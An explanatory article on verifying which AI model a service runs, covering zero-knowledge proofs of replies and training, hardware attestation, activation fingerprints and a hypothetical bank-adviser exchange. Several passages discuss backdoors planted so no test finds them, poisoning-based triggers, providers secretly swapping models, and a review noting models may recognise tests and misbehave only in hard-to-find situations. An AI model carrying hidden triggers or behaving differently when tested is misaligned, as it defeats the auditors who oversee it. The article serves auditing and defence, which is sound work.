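The table shows how the limit and the proving time change with the number of prompts. It uses the 42 seconds for Qwen2.5 and assumes one GPU, with a separate proof for each prompt and its reply:

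| Prompts without a failure | Failure rate at 95% confidence | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | below 1% | 3.5 hours |
| 3,000 | below 0.1% | 35 hours |
| 30,000 | below 0.01% | 15 days |
| 3,000,000 | below 0.0001% | 4 years |

A test of 3,000 prompts is therefore practical for a small model, but a model that passes could still produce many failures. At a failure rate of just under 0.1%, a service with a million requests a day would give almost 1,000 bad replies. Proving that a failure is extremely rare takes far too long on one GPU, although the developer could split the work among many.

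The calculation also assumes a single attempt. A developer with 20 versions of a model, each with a failure rate of 0.1%, could have them all tested and publish only a passing result. The chance that at least one would pass is about 64%. The auditor therefore has to publish failed tests as well.

The limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Suppose the model fails on every request in a certain language, and one prompt in 10,000 is in that language. A test of 3,000 prompts has about a 74% chance of including none of them. The developer could then truthfully report a failure rate below 0.1%, even though the model fails on every request in that language. The limit does not apply to attackers either, because they search for prompts that cause failures instead of drawing them at random. Changing the system prompt after the test can also change how the model answers.

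More testing does not fully solve this problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a developer can plant some behaviours that no efficient test will find.

This limit does not cover every planted behaviour. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studied behaviours planted only through the labels on poisoned training examples, the most common method in research on language models. Kaneko proved that a defender who can inspect the weights and already has examples that trigger such a behaviour can work out what triggers it with no more labelled examples than the attacker used. But a zero-knowledge audit hides the weights, and an auditor who suspects nothing has no such examples.

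### Proving the training steps

An auditor can also ask how the developer trained the model. Training consists of many small steps, and a model with a single weight can illustrate one. Suppose the model multiplies its input by w = 3, the input is 2 and the correct output is 10.

1. In the forward pass, the model computes 3·2 = 6. The squared error, which serves as the loss here, is (6 − 10)² = 16.
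2. In the backward pass, the computer works out how the loss changes with the weight. This number, the gradient, is 2·(6 − 10)·2 = −16.
3. In the update, the computer moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 3 + 0.16 = 3.16.

The new output is 6.32 and the loss falls to about 13.5. zkLLMPoT proves only calculations like the first one, run on the finished model. A proof of training has to cover all three calculations for every training step.

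VeriLoRA does this for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation. The developer leaves a large table of weights unchanged and trains two narrow tables whose product is added to it. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, this can reduce the number of trained weights from 16.8 million to about 65,000. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses the system's original name, reports tests on models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Proving a step with one training example took 122 to 249 seconds, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. According to Xia and colleagues, the proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the step.

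The two approaches compare as follows for a model with 13 billion weights:

| | VeriLoRA | zkLLMPoT |
|---|---|---|
| What it proves | one fine-tuning step | one test result |
| Proving time | 249 s, plus 554 s for commitments | 131 s, plus about half an hour once for the weights |
| Time after 1,000 training steps | about 9 days, if the developer repeats all the commitments | unchanged |
| What an auditor learns | the developer followed the declared procedure | how the model did on the auditor's texts |
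| What stays unknown | how the finished model behaves | how the developer trained it |

An auditor of a medical model might want one proof that the developer trained it only on approved patient records and another that it gives good answers.

Proofs of separate training steps are not enough, because the developer might leave out some steps or choose convenient examples. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) therefore describes a single proof for the whole run. It shows that the released model was made from a public starting model by a declared training program, using examples drawn by a fixed rule from a committed dataset. According to Xia and colleagues, this reportedly takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, but the size of the model is not known.

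The random numbers used in training need similar protection. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed in 2022 that, for certain simple networks, a developer that controls these numbers can plant hidden behaviour while following the rest of the declared procedure exactly. The auditor has to supply the random numbers or obtain proof that the developer drew them fairly.

### A proposal for the largest training runs

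Proving every step of a large training run would make it many times more expensive. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed proving a random sample of the steps. They want to help governments enforce rules on the most powerful models. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk, but regulators have to rely on developers' own reports of how much computing they used.

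The scheme would work like this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights, and can also declare a limit on the total computing.
2. During training, the chips hash some of the intermediate results at every step. Separate devices on the network hash the messages that pass between the machines.
3. The auditor picks a step and some positions in its results at random. The developer reruns the step and proves that the values at those positions match the hashes and follow from the declared procedure.

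The network devices provide evidence independent of the developer, who could otherwise publish consistent hashes for a training run that never took place. Each proof updates a running total of the computing used, and the developer cannot make a valid proof once that total exceeds the limit.

An auditor who checks 4,605 random positions would almost certainly notice if at least 1% of the values were wrong. The chance of missing this is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. If only 0.1% were wrong, the chance of missing it would rise to about 1%, and an error in one value out of a million would nearly always go undetected. The scheme is therefore much better at detecting a different training procedure than a small, targeted change.

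Unlike most earlier systems, this one would check the floating-point arithmetic that the chips perform. Song's design for chat services accepts small rounding differences, whereas Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want the chips to give exactly the same result every time. They estimate that this and the hashing would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips repeat their results exactly, which slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2% in tests with a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. The figure for a model with 405 billion weights is an extrapolation.

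Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof of concept ready for deployment is about 36 months away, in mid-2029. This looks optimistic, because they list thirteen unsolved problems and say the date depends on coordinated progress. They consider the proof of the backward pass the riskiest, and say nobody has demonstrated one for a model with a million weights or more. That claim is too broad, because ZKAudit and VeriLoRA have both proved backward passes in larger models, though only with whole-number arithmetic. A proof for the floating-point arithmetic in this proposal would be new.

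The first version would also leave out much of how developers build leading models today, including mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs), and training spread over several data centres. Even a complete version would cover only the training run that the developer declared, so a regulator would need other evidence that the company was not training a second model on chips elsewhere.

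## Trusted hardware and activation fingerprints as alternatives

An AI service can give evidence of what it runs with far less computing than a zero-knowledge proof takes, but the customer has to trust more people and equipment. A chip in the server can sign a report on the server's software, or somebody with a copy of the model can recompute a reply and compare the results.

### How a phone checks a server

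Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that need a larger model than the device can run. Encryption normally protects such a request only on its way to the data centre, because the model has to work on readable text. Apple's 2024 account of the design, *Private Cloud Compute*, sets the stricter goal that nobody except the user can read the request, not even Apple's staff while a server is processing it.

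The design depends on attestation, a signed report from a chip stating which software it is running. A request goes as follows:

1. When the server starts, it hashes its programs. These hashes are called measurements. The server refuses to run any program that Apple has not signed.
2. The chip signs the measurements together with a public key. The matching secret key cannot leave the chip.
3. The phone checks the signature and the server's certificate, and looks for the measurements in a public log of PCC software.
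4. If it finds them, it encrypts the prompt so that only the holder of the secret key can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The public key in the report prevents a relay attack, in which a fake server forwards a genuine report from another machine, as in the mafia fraud. The phone encrypts the prompt with the key of the machine that made the report, so the fake server cannot read it.

The log stops Apple from secretly connecting one customer's phone to a server with altered software, because the phone would reject any measurement that is not on the public list. Apple cannot remove an entry without being detected. However, researchers cannot learn what a program does from its hash alone. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, or once the relevant update is available if that is sooner. A harmful version could therefore run for up to 90 days before outsiders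 could examine it.

### Hiding who is asking

PCC also has to check its callers without identifying them. Each request carries a single-use credential made with an RSA blind signature. In RSA, the signer raises a number to a secret power, and anyone can check the result with a public power. A toy version keeps remainders after division by 33 and uses the secret power 7 and the public power 3:

1. The phone picks a credential number, here 5, and a random number, here 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ and sends the result, 40, which leaves 7.
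2. The signer confirms that the phone may use the service and raises 7 to the power 7, which leaves 28.
3. The phone divides 28 by its random number and gets 14.
4. Later, the phone presents 5 and 14. The server checks that 14³ leaves 5.

The signer received only 7, and the server receives only 5 and 14. Any other credential could have produced 7 with a suitable random number, so the two companies or departments involved cannot match their records.

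A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address. The phone encrypts its request for a small group of servers, which a load balancer chooses without knowing whose request it is. An attacker who broke into one server could read a small share of all requests but could not target a particular person.

### What attestation shows about the model

A valid report shows that a genuine chip started software on the public list, but it covers the model only indirectly. Apple protects the model files with the same integrity check as the code, so an altered file should fail it. The customer still relies on Apple to say which model an approved file contains. FlashProve's commitments have the same limitation.

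Attestation covers more than FlashProve does in some respects. The report can cover the hidden prompt, the sampling rule and the program that filters replies, if the measured software includes them. The provider can also serve the original floating-point model, which avoids the mismatch with an integer version.

The chip measures programs when they start, not each calculation they make, so the report would stay valid even if a fault in an approved program changed the reply. The report also does not contain the reply, so a user cannot show the report to someone else as evidence of what the model wrote. A server could provide that evidence by signing its replies with an attested key, but the recipient would still have to trust the hardware.

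The main advantage of trusted hardware over a zero-knowledge proof of a reply is that the provider cannot read the prompt. FlashProve hides the model's weights from the customer but doesn't hide the customer's text from the provider, who needs it to produce the reply and the proof.

Attestation also adds little delay. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured the slowdown on Nvidia's H100, the GPU in the FlashProve test. Turning on the chip's protections slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%, and the slowdown was close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of the slowdown came from moving data between the main processor and the GPU. The H100 is no longer Nvidia's newest design, so newer chips may differ.

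### Google's Private AI Compute

Google offers a similar service for its Gemini models, which run on its own AI chips, called TPUs. The first version, from November 2025, required users to trust Google more than PCC requires them to trust Apple. The security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days on a review. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the phone encrypts its data for a fixed public key. A Google key store uses the matching secret key only for servers approved by Borg Prime, the central system that manages Google's computing tasks. Borg Prime checks the attestation, and the phone relies on that check.

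A rogue administrator would find it very hard to bypass this arrangement, but Google itself could do so by having Borg Prime approve a server that copied users' data. NCC Group considered some such power unavoidable, because whoever designs the chip can always build in a way to leak data. In theory, a provider could compute on encrypted text instead, but the reviewers judged the known methods far too slow for a modern AI model.

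Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) promised that a later release would let outside experts inspect the attestation. According to Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* (2026), Google published a tamper-proof record of its server software in September 2026 and said devices would be able to verify the software before sending personal data. That would bring the system much closer to Apple's.

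The same update describes a planned memory that follows users across devices. Until now, the service has erased everything when a task ends. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced encrypted storage whose keys stay on the user's devices. A protected server would briefly decrypt the data to answer a request. The hardware's protection would then matter more, because a break-in during decryption could expose months of personal context along with the latest prompt.

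Other companies can build services of this kind too. Google Cloud offers software that lets an app check a server's attestation before sending a prompt.

### What the user has to trust

Attestation relies on trust in the chip maker, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics. Anyone who obtained the maker's signing keys could produce a convincing report for any software. Attestation also depends on the firmware, which controls the chip at the lowest level, having no serious faults, and on nobody tampering with the machine.

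Apple photographs the parts of each server at high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer watches the checks at the data centre. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) contains a report by the accountants Ernst & Young, who examined the controls over how Apple prepares these servers. Apple still assumes that a skilled attacker might open a server and read the data inside, so it makes individual users hard to target.

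In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip among the hardware, and describes a gradual rollout of the full protections over the summer. Attestation for parts that could leak users' data relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so one stolen signing key should not be enough to forge it. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that the software managing the host machines is open source. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple is keeping its own servers alongside Google's.

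Google also depends on another manufacturer. Its first confidential TPU uses AMD processors as hosts, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*.

Publishing the software helps researchers find mistakes, but attackers may still find them first. Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, reports that Apple paid the researcher Drinor Selmanaj $150,000 for finding a flaw in PCC. A faulty check during start-up let Selmanaj write files with the highest system privileges and send data linked to AI requests to another machine.

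Researchers have also extracted secrets from trusted hardware through physical attacks, and chip makers such as Intel and AMD have replied that their protections are not designed to stop attackers with physical access. That answer is reasonable for attacks by strangers, but it gives much less reassurance to a customer who suspects the provider, because the provider owns or rents the building that houses the machines.

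### Comparing a reply with a recomputation

Anyone who has the weights can, without special chips, check a reply by running the model over the finished text. Rounding differs between machines, so the checker has to decide how large a difference to accept.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the intermediate values inside the model. The provider records the 128 largest activations in the last layer once every 32 tokens. Large values are suitable for a fingerprint because rounding disturbs them less than small ones.

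The provider saves space by turning positions and values into a formula. Suppose the two largest activations are 5 at position 1 and 9 at position 3. The formula 3 + 2x gives both values, so the provider sends only the numbers 3 and 2. The checker runs the model, finds its own largest activations and puts their positions into the formula. If they are also at positions 1 and 3, the formula gives 5 and 9, which the checker compares with its own values. If a different model had its largest activation at position 4, the formula would give 11, which would probably not match that activation's value.

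TOPLOC's real fingerprint uses remainders and takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space the full activations would need. The checker accepts it if at most 38 of the 128 values have a different power of two and the rest are close enough. In tests on three models with roughly 8 to 10 billion weights, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms.

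In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that TOPLOC's fixed limits miss smaller changes such as quantisation. Their own activation check compresses the activations with random projections. They also designed Token-DiFR, which needs only the tokens. In this check, the provider and the checker share the random seed for sampling.

Suppose a model gives two tokens the scores 2.0 and 1.5, and the seed produces the random additions −0.3 and 0.6. The totals are 1.7 and 2.1, so the provider has to send the second token. A checker with a different GPU might get 1.69 and 2.11 and would still choose the second token. If the provider had sent the first token, the checker would record a gap of 0.42 between the totals. Rounding differences usually cause only small gaps, so large ones are suspicious. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

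### How well DiFR detects cheaper models

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, collecting about a million tokens for each of nine setups per model. Some setups were honest but used different GPUs or software. Others had a deliberate fault, such as weights reduced to four bits. The researchers then measured how well each method separated honest from faulty batches at a false-alarm rate of at most 1%:

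| Fault | Tokens needed by Token-DiFR | Tokens needed by the activation check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights reduced to 4 bits | up to 300 | 2 to 4 |
| Stored values for earlier tokens reduced to 8 bits | about 1,000 to 5,000 | about 4 to 20 |
| Wrong random seed | about 100 to 500 | does not check sampling |
| Sampling slightly more random than promised | a few thousand, but unreliable for one model on mixed hardware | does not check sampling |

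For four-bit weights, both methods scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, so they caught almost every faulty batch within the limit on false alarms. Even so, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, an audit of 1,000 honest batches would raise about ten false alarms. The auditor should test more tokens before accusing anyone, preferably on the provider's type of GPU, because unusual rounding could cause the same false alarm twice.

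These checks can also expose unintended faults. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug in Anthropic's service that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts and went unnoticed for weeks. A valid attestation would not have revealed such a bug if the faulty program was on the approved list.

The activation checks do not show that the promised model wrote the text. A provider could write a reply with a small model, run the promised model once over the finished text and send a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this removes the reason to cheat, because the provider has to run the promised model anyway. But they say that a model often reads text three to five times faster than it writes it, so a provider could save more than half the cost if its small model was cheap enough. Token-DiFR makes this much harder, because the small model would have to choose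 nearly the same tokens as the promised model.

All of these methods require the checker to have the model's weights and the full text. Customers of open models can use Token-DiFR today by asking for greedy decoding, which removes the need for a shared seed. If the weights are secret, only the provider or an auditor with access to them can run the check.

### Known tokens in a hidden prompt

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines a hidden prompt with a simple fingerprint. The user sends the prompt in a form the provider can compute on without reading, and inserts three extra tokens at random positions. The model processes these tokens separately, so they don't affect the reply. The user then compares their scores with a list that a trusted party prepared in advance.

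Honest runs on different batch sizes differed from the list by at most 10.9. The smallest difference from a changed model was 471, after a single step of fine-tuning, so a limit of 15 to 20 separated the two groups completely. For a 100-token prompt, a provider would have about a 1 in 177,000 chance of guessing where the three tokens were. A provider that skipped one of the 103 tokens would pass 97% of the time, but it would save almost no computation.

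Pal and colleagues estimate that one run of a 7-billion-weight model with the check takes about one-fifteenth as long as the best zero-knowledge proof. Most of that time is spent hiding the prompt, so the check makes sense mainly for users who already want that privacy. The check also assumes that the weights are public.

### Opening a few random paths

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that keeps the commitments of a zero-knowledge proof but omits most of the rest. The provider commits to all the activations in a Merkle tree. The customer picks a random output value and asks the provider to open it, along with the values and weights that produced it.

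For example, if the inputs are 2 and 3 and their weights are 4 and −1, the result should be 8 − 3 = 5. The customer checks this, picks one of the two inputs at random and repeats the check one layer earlier, until the path reaches the prompt. Checking a full path works better than checking isolated values. The activations of two different models often diverge only in the later layers, which a full path always includes, and the path ends at an input that the provider cannot change.

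Opening a few paths takes milliseconds, while a full proof takes minutes, but the customer loses the guarantee that every step is correct. The protocol is designed to detect a model that behaves very differently from the promised one, and could miss a small change to a single reply. Its security also depends partly on a conjecture that false activations are hard to construct. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging activations for an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, and all failed, but a better attack may exist.

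The protocol is also not zero-knowledge, because each opening reveals some of the weights and activations. FlashProve-Next avoids this by running its random checks inside a zero-knowledge proof, which takes much longer.

Anchuri and colleagues describe another option for customers who can send the same request to two providers, at least one of which is honest. If the answers differ, the customer compares the providers' records at the halfway point, then at the midpoint of the half where they first diverge, and so on. For a computation with a billion steps, about 30 comparisons would find the first disputed step, and the customer would recompute only that step. Both providers would need to round the same way, or the search might end at a harmless rounding difference.

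### The methods compared

The costs in this table come from tests on different models and machines, so they show only the rough scale:

| Method | What it shows | Who can check | Cost | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | the integer version of a committed model gives this token | anyone with the proof and the full text | about 72 times the GPU time of processing the request | the cryptography, the verifier's code and whoever vouches for the commitment |
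| Attested hardware, such as PCC | a genuine chip started approved software, and the provider cannot read the prompt | the user's device, before it sends anything | a slowdown below 7% for most requests on an H100 | the chip makers, the firmware, the data centre's security and the people who inspect the software |
| TOPLOC | the promised model gives similar activations for this text | anyone with the weights and the text | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus one run over the text | the limits for rounding, and that the provider did not write the text with another model |
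| Token-DiFR | the tokens fit the promised model, settings and seed | anyone with the weights, the text and the seed | one run over the text | the limits for rounding and the choice of seed |
| Known tokens in a hidden prompt | the promised model processed the known tokens | the user | about a fifteenth of a zero-knowledge proof | the method that hides the prompt and whoever prepared the list |
| Random paths | a very different model probably did not produce the reply | a customer with a commitment to the weights | milliseconds, but reveals some weights | the conjecture about forged activations and whoever vouches for the commitment |

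## A two-way check worked through: what each side still does not know

No published protocol or product appears to combine a customer's proofs of age and uniqueness with a service's proof of its replies. Song's FlashProve-Next comes closest on the service's side. The statement the service proves contains random numbers from both parties and a session identifier, but the customer proves nothing. The exchange below is therefore hypothetical. Its parts exist separately, but nobody has built the whole or analysed its security.

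Eva, an invented customer, wants to borrow €12,000 to repair her roof. A bank offers every adult one free consultation a year with an AI adviser, and advertises that the adviser runs a well-known model. Eva wants to ask whether to repay the loan, at 7% interest, over three years or five. She would rather not give her name until she applies.

### The exchange, message by message

The bank has already published a fingerprint of the model's weights and the hidden prompt, as in Song's design. Eva's phone opens an encrypted connection, and the two sides exchange random numbers. They hash these numbers together with the connection's channel value to produce a session code, which goes into every later signature and proof.

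| | Sender | Message | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eva's phone | a random number | nothing yet, but it makes the session code new |
| 2 | Bank | its own random number, the fingerprint, and a signature on the fingerprint and session code | the other end of the connection holds the bank's key, and the bank has chosen a fingerprint before seeing the question |
| 3 | Eva's phone | an age proof | the phone holds a valid adult credential |
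| 4 | Eva's phone | a World ID proof with a nullifier for "loan advice 2026" | the account has not yet used this year's consultation |
| 5 | Eva's phone | the question | what the reply has to answer |
| 6 | Bank | the reply, and a signed hash of the session code, question, reply and record of the computation | the bank cannot later swap the reply or the record |
| 7 | Bank, some minutes later | a proof for the reply | the bank holds weights and a prompt that match the fingerprint and give this reply to this question |

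Whited's limit is one login protocol per connection, so the construction uses the channel value once, to make the session code, and treats all seven messages as one protocol.

The session code stops people from mixing parts of different conversations. A fraudster can't combine one visitor's age proof with a World ID proof from another visitor's session, and the bank can't send Eva a proof for a reply it gave somebody else last week. Like channel binding, the code also defeats a fake bank website that forwards messages.

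The bank also has to send its random number before it sees the question, so it can't choose one to suit the answer. Song's design, by contrast, does not stop a provider from trying many numbers until the random sampling gives a reply it likes.

Eva may mention in a second question that her job contract ends next year. Song's statement ties each answer to what came before by including fingerprints of the conversation before and after each reply. In Song's tests, the verifier rejected a proof after somebody had tampered with the earlier state.

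If the bank rents the model, it has to pass the session code to the company that runs the model, and that company makes the proof.

The first four messages would take a few seconds, mostly for the two proofs on the phone. Message 7 is furthest from everyday use. FlashProve has no place for a session code, and FlashProve-Next has proved complete replies only from small models. Eva's phone therefore has to store the text and message 6 until the proof arrives, and the connection may close before then. If no proof comes, message 6 is evidence that the bank owes her a proof. She could show the record to a financial ombudsman, but it contains no name, so it would not show that the adviser was talking to her.

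### What Eva wants to know

The table shows what Eva has learned if every check succeeds, what she could learn with more work, and what she cannot learn from any proof of this kind.

| Eva's question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Am I connected to the bank? | Proved | The bank signed the session code with the key in its certificate. |
| Is this a reply to my question, and not an old copy? | Proved | The statement contains the question, the reply and the session code. |
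| Does the fingerprint belong to the advertised model? | Provable at a price if the weights are public, otherwise not provable | Anyone can recompute some fingerprints from public weights. For secret weights, the developer has to vouch. |
| Is this the version that was tested? | Provable at a price | The auditor has to test the committed model and publish its fingerprint. |
| Does the proof cover the whole reply? | Provable at a price | Checking every token exactly takes more computation or a different prover. |
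| Is there no hidden instruction that favours the bank? | Not provable | A proof can show which prompt the bank used, but not that the prompt and the weights are impartial. |
| Does my question stay private? | Not provable | The bank needs readable text to answer it. |
| Is the advice correct? | Not provable | Nobody has a formal definition of good advice for Eva. |
| Will the model behave well tomorrow? | Not provable | The proof covers one finished reply. |

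Covering the whole reply matters here because changing "three" to "five" could take just one token, and FlashProve's default proof and Song's random checks would probably miss that change. Song also does not cover text from other models, such as a summary of the hidden reasoning, unless the provider commits to those models separately. A bank that ran each reply through a second model to soften its warnings would need to commit to that model too.

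Sable covers every token for a few cents, which is very little compared with the interest on a loan, but the bank would have to use an open model and show Eva its hidden prompt. Both requirements benefit the borrower. A bank that wanted to convince her would do better with an open model and a published prompt than with a secret model and a zero-knowledge proof.

The bank could profit from the hidden prompt. Eva would pay about €371 a month and €1,339 in total interest over three years, or about €238 a month and €2,257 in total interest over five. A prompt that told the model to recommend the longest term a customer would accept could therefore cost her €918 in extra interest, and the proof would still verify. The bank could publish the prompt, or let an auditor read it and sign a statement about its contents. The proof would then show that the bank had used that prompt. But the bank or the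 developer could also have trained the model to prefer long loans. That preference would be spread over billions of weights, which nobody can read the way they can read a prompt, and tests can miss it.

Eva can check the monthly payments in the advice herself with any loan calculator, and a tool call with its own proof could also confirm them. Whether three years is the better choice depends on whether she can afford €371 a month and how secure her job is.

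To hide her question from the bank's staff, Eva would need attested hardware or a model on her own phone.

The bank can publish a new fingerprint at any time. Song's design makes such updates public, so Eva's phone could at least warn her of a change. If the fingerprint stays the same, the weights and the prompt have not changed, but a new question can still bring out behaviour that no earlier question did.

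### Linking the fingerprint to a name

A proof ties Eva's reply to a fingerprint, a string of characters that means nothing until somebody publishes it and states what it stands for. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes the same gap between training and use. A proof of training shows that an honestly trained model exists, and a proof of a reply shows that some model gave the output. Unless something links the two proofs, the customer cannot tell whether they concern the same model.

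In Eva's case, three signed records could provide the link:

1. The developer states that version 3 of its model has fingerprint F.
2. The auditor states that it tested the model with fingerprint F and a prompt with fingerprint P, and gives the date and the results.
3. The bank states that its adviser uses F and P.

Eva's phone would compare the records with the fingerprints in the proof. The signers should put the records in a public log, like Apple's log of server software, so that the bank can't show one fingerprint to the auditor and another to Eva.

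If the prover is Solberg's Sable and its weights are public, anyone can recompute the fingerprint, so Eva does not have to trust the developer for the first record. If the weights are secret, she does have to trust the developer, and the model's stated size cannot replace that trust. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a valid proof does not establish that a model of the advertised size did the work. Song therefore relies on an official identifier from the developer rather than a published number of weights.

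Fingerprints can also fail to match for innocent reasons. Many provers work on a converted version of the model, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability* points out that the user has to trust the conversion. An auditor should therefore test the converted version if the proofs cover that version.

Each FlashProve commitment covers only a limited number of requests, so a busy provider would have to publish new commitments to the same weights, and somebody would have to vouch for each one. An extra zero-knowledge proof could show that the old and new commitments contain the same weights, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability* says linking proofs this way is unlikely to be efficient. Song's commitment has no request limit, so it avoids this problem.

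All of this depends on the bank's cooperation. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted AI models, found only one defence that customers can run alone against a dishonest provider. Model equality testing compares replies from the service with replies from a reference copy of the model. With about ten samples per prompt, it detected a range of changes with a median success rate of 77.4%. Customers have no reference copy of a secret model, so they can only compare the service's replies with its past ones. This can show that something has changed, but not which model the service was using originally. One consultation a year would give Eva far too few samples, but a consumer group could run such a test for her.

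### Why the link to an audit matters

The best argument for these proofs is that they make an auditor's findings apply to the model customers use. Pogorelec points out that an outside evaluator currently cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one being served. A bank could give its auditor a cautious AI adviser and then give customers one with extra training in selling loans. Both could have the same name and writing style.

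Matching fingerprints would prevent this substitution if the proof covers enough of each reply. A changed model would have a different fingerprint, which would not be in the auditor's record. Constantin mentions a similar use for regulators, who could check that a provider's chips are serving approved models.

The link would remain useful after the conversation. Suppose the auditor discovers in March that the model with fingerprint F gives bad advice to people on temporary contracts. Eva could check the fingerprint in her stored proof and see that her advice came from that model. Without the proof, she would have to trust the bank about which version was running on the day she asked.

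The value of the link depends on how much an audit can establish. In a recent example, Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), among other things, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

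Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

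Jurkovic and colleagues based their review, which they describe as relatively lightweight, only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic also lists reasons for doubt in the report. Its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and some may misbehave only in situations that are hard to find.

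Closer access does not remove the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. For a related study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it.

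A fingerprint in each of these reviews would have shown exactly which models the findings were about, but it would not have made the findings more certain. It could even mislead customers, who might take a green tick next to "audited model" to mean that the model is safe, when the auditor had offered only a best guess.

An audit of loan advice should be much more reliable than an audit for hidden aims. An auditor can write thousands of questions from imaginary borrowers, work out the costs of each loan, and count how often the adviser recommends the more expensive one without a good reason. Nobody can test for hidden aims so directly. Proofs that link replies to audits are therefore most useful when the audit covers a narrow question whose answer can be checked.

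### What the bank still does not know

The bank knows that its visitor's phone holds a valid adult credential, and that the World ID account presented has not yet been used for its consultation this year. It does not know whether the credential and the account belong to the same person. The session code shows that both proofs were made for one connection, but a 16-year-old could use their own World ID account on a phone that holds a parent's age credential. World ID accounts can hold credentials from different issuers, so one proof could in principle cover both facts if an issuer of age credentials joined the system.

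The bank also cannot tell whether Eva is typing or whether it is a friend, a program or someone who bought the account. What Eva writes about herself is also unproved. If she claims to earn €3,000 a month, the adviser will base its answer on that figure whether or not it is true. The bank could get better evidence if her employer or the tax office signed a record of her income. Her phone could then prove that the amount was above a limit without revealing it. But the bank would depend on the employer's honesty, much as Eva depends on whoever vouches for the fingerprint. No record can prove that she will keep her job or repay the loan.

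Free advice does not require most of this information, but a loan does. When Eva applies, the bank will want her name and credit history, so she will no longer be anonymous to it. If she applies in the same session, the bank can attach her name to everything she asked before, including the question about her job contract. If she starts a new session, the two sessions will not share a session code, but the bank could still link them by her network address, the time of her visit or the unusual details of her roof.
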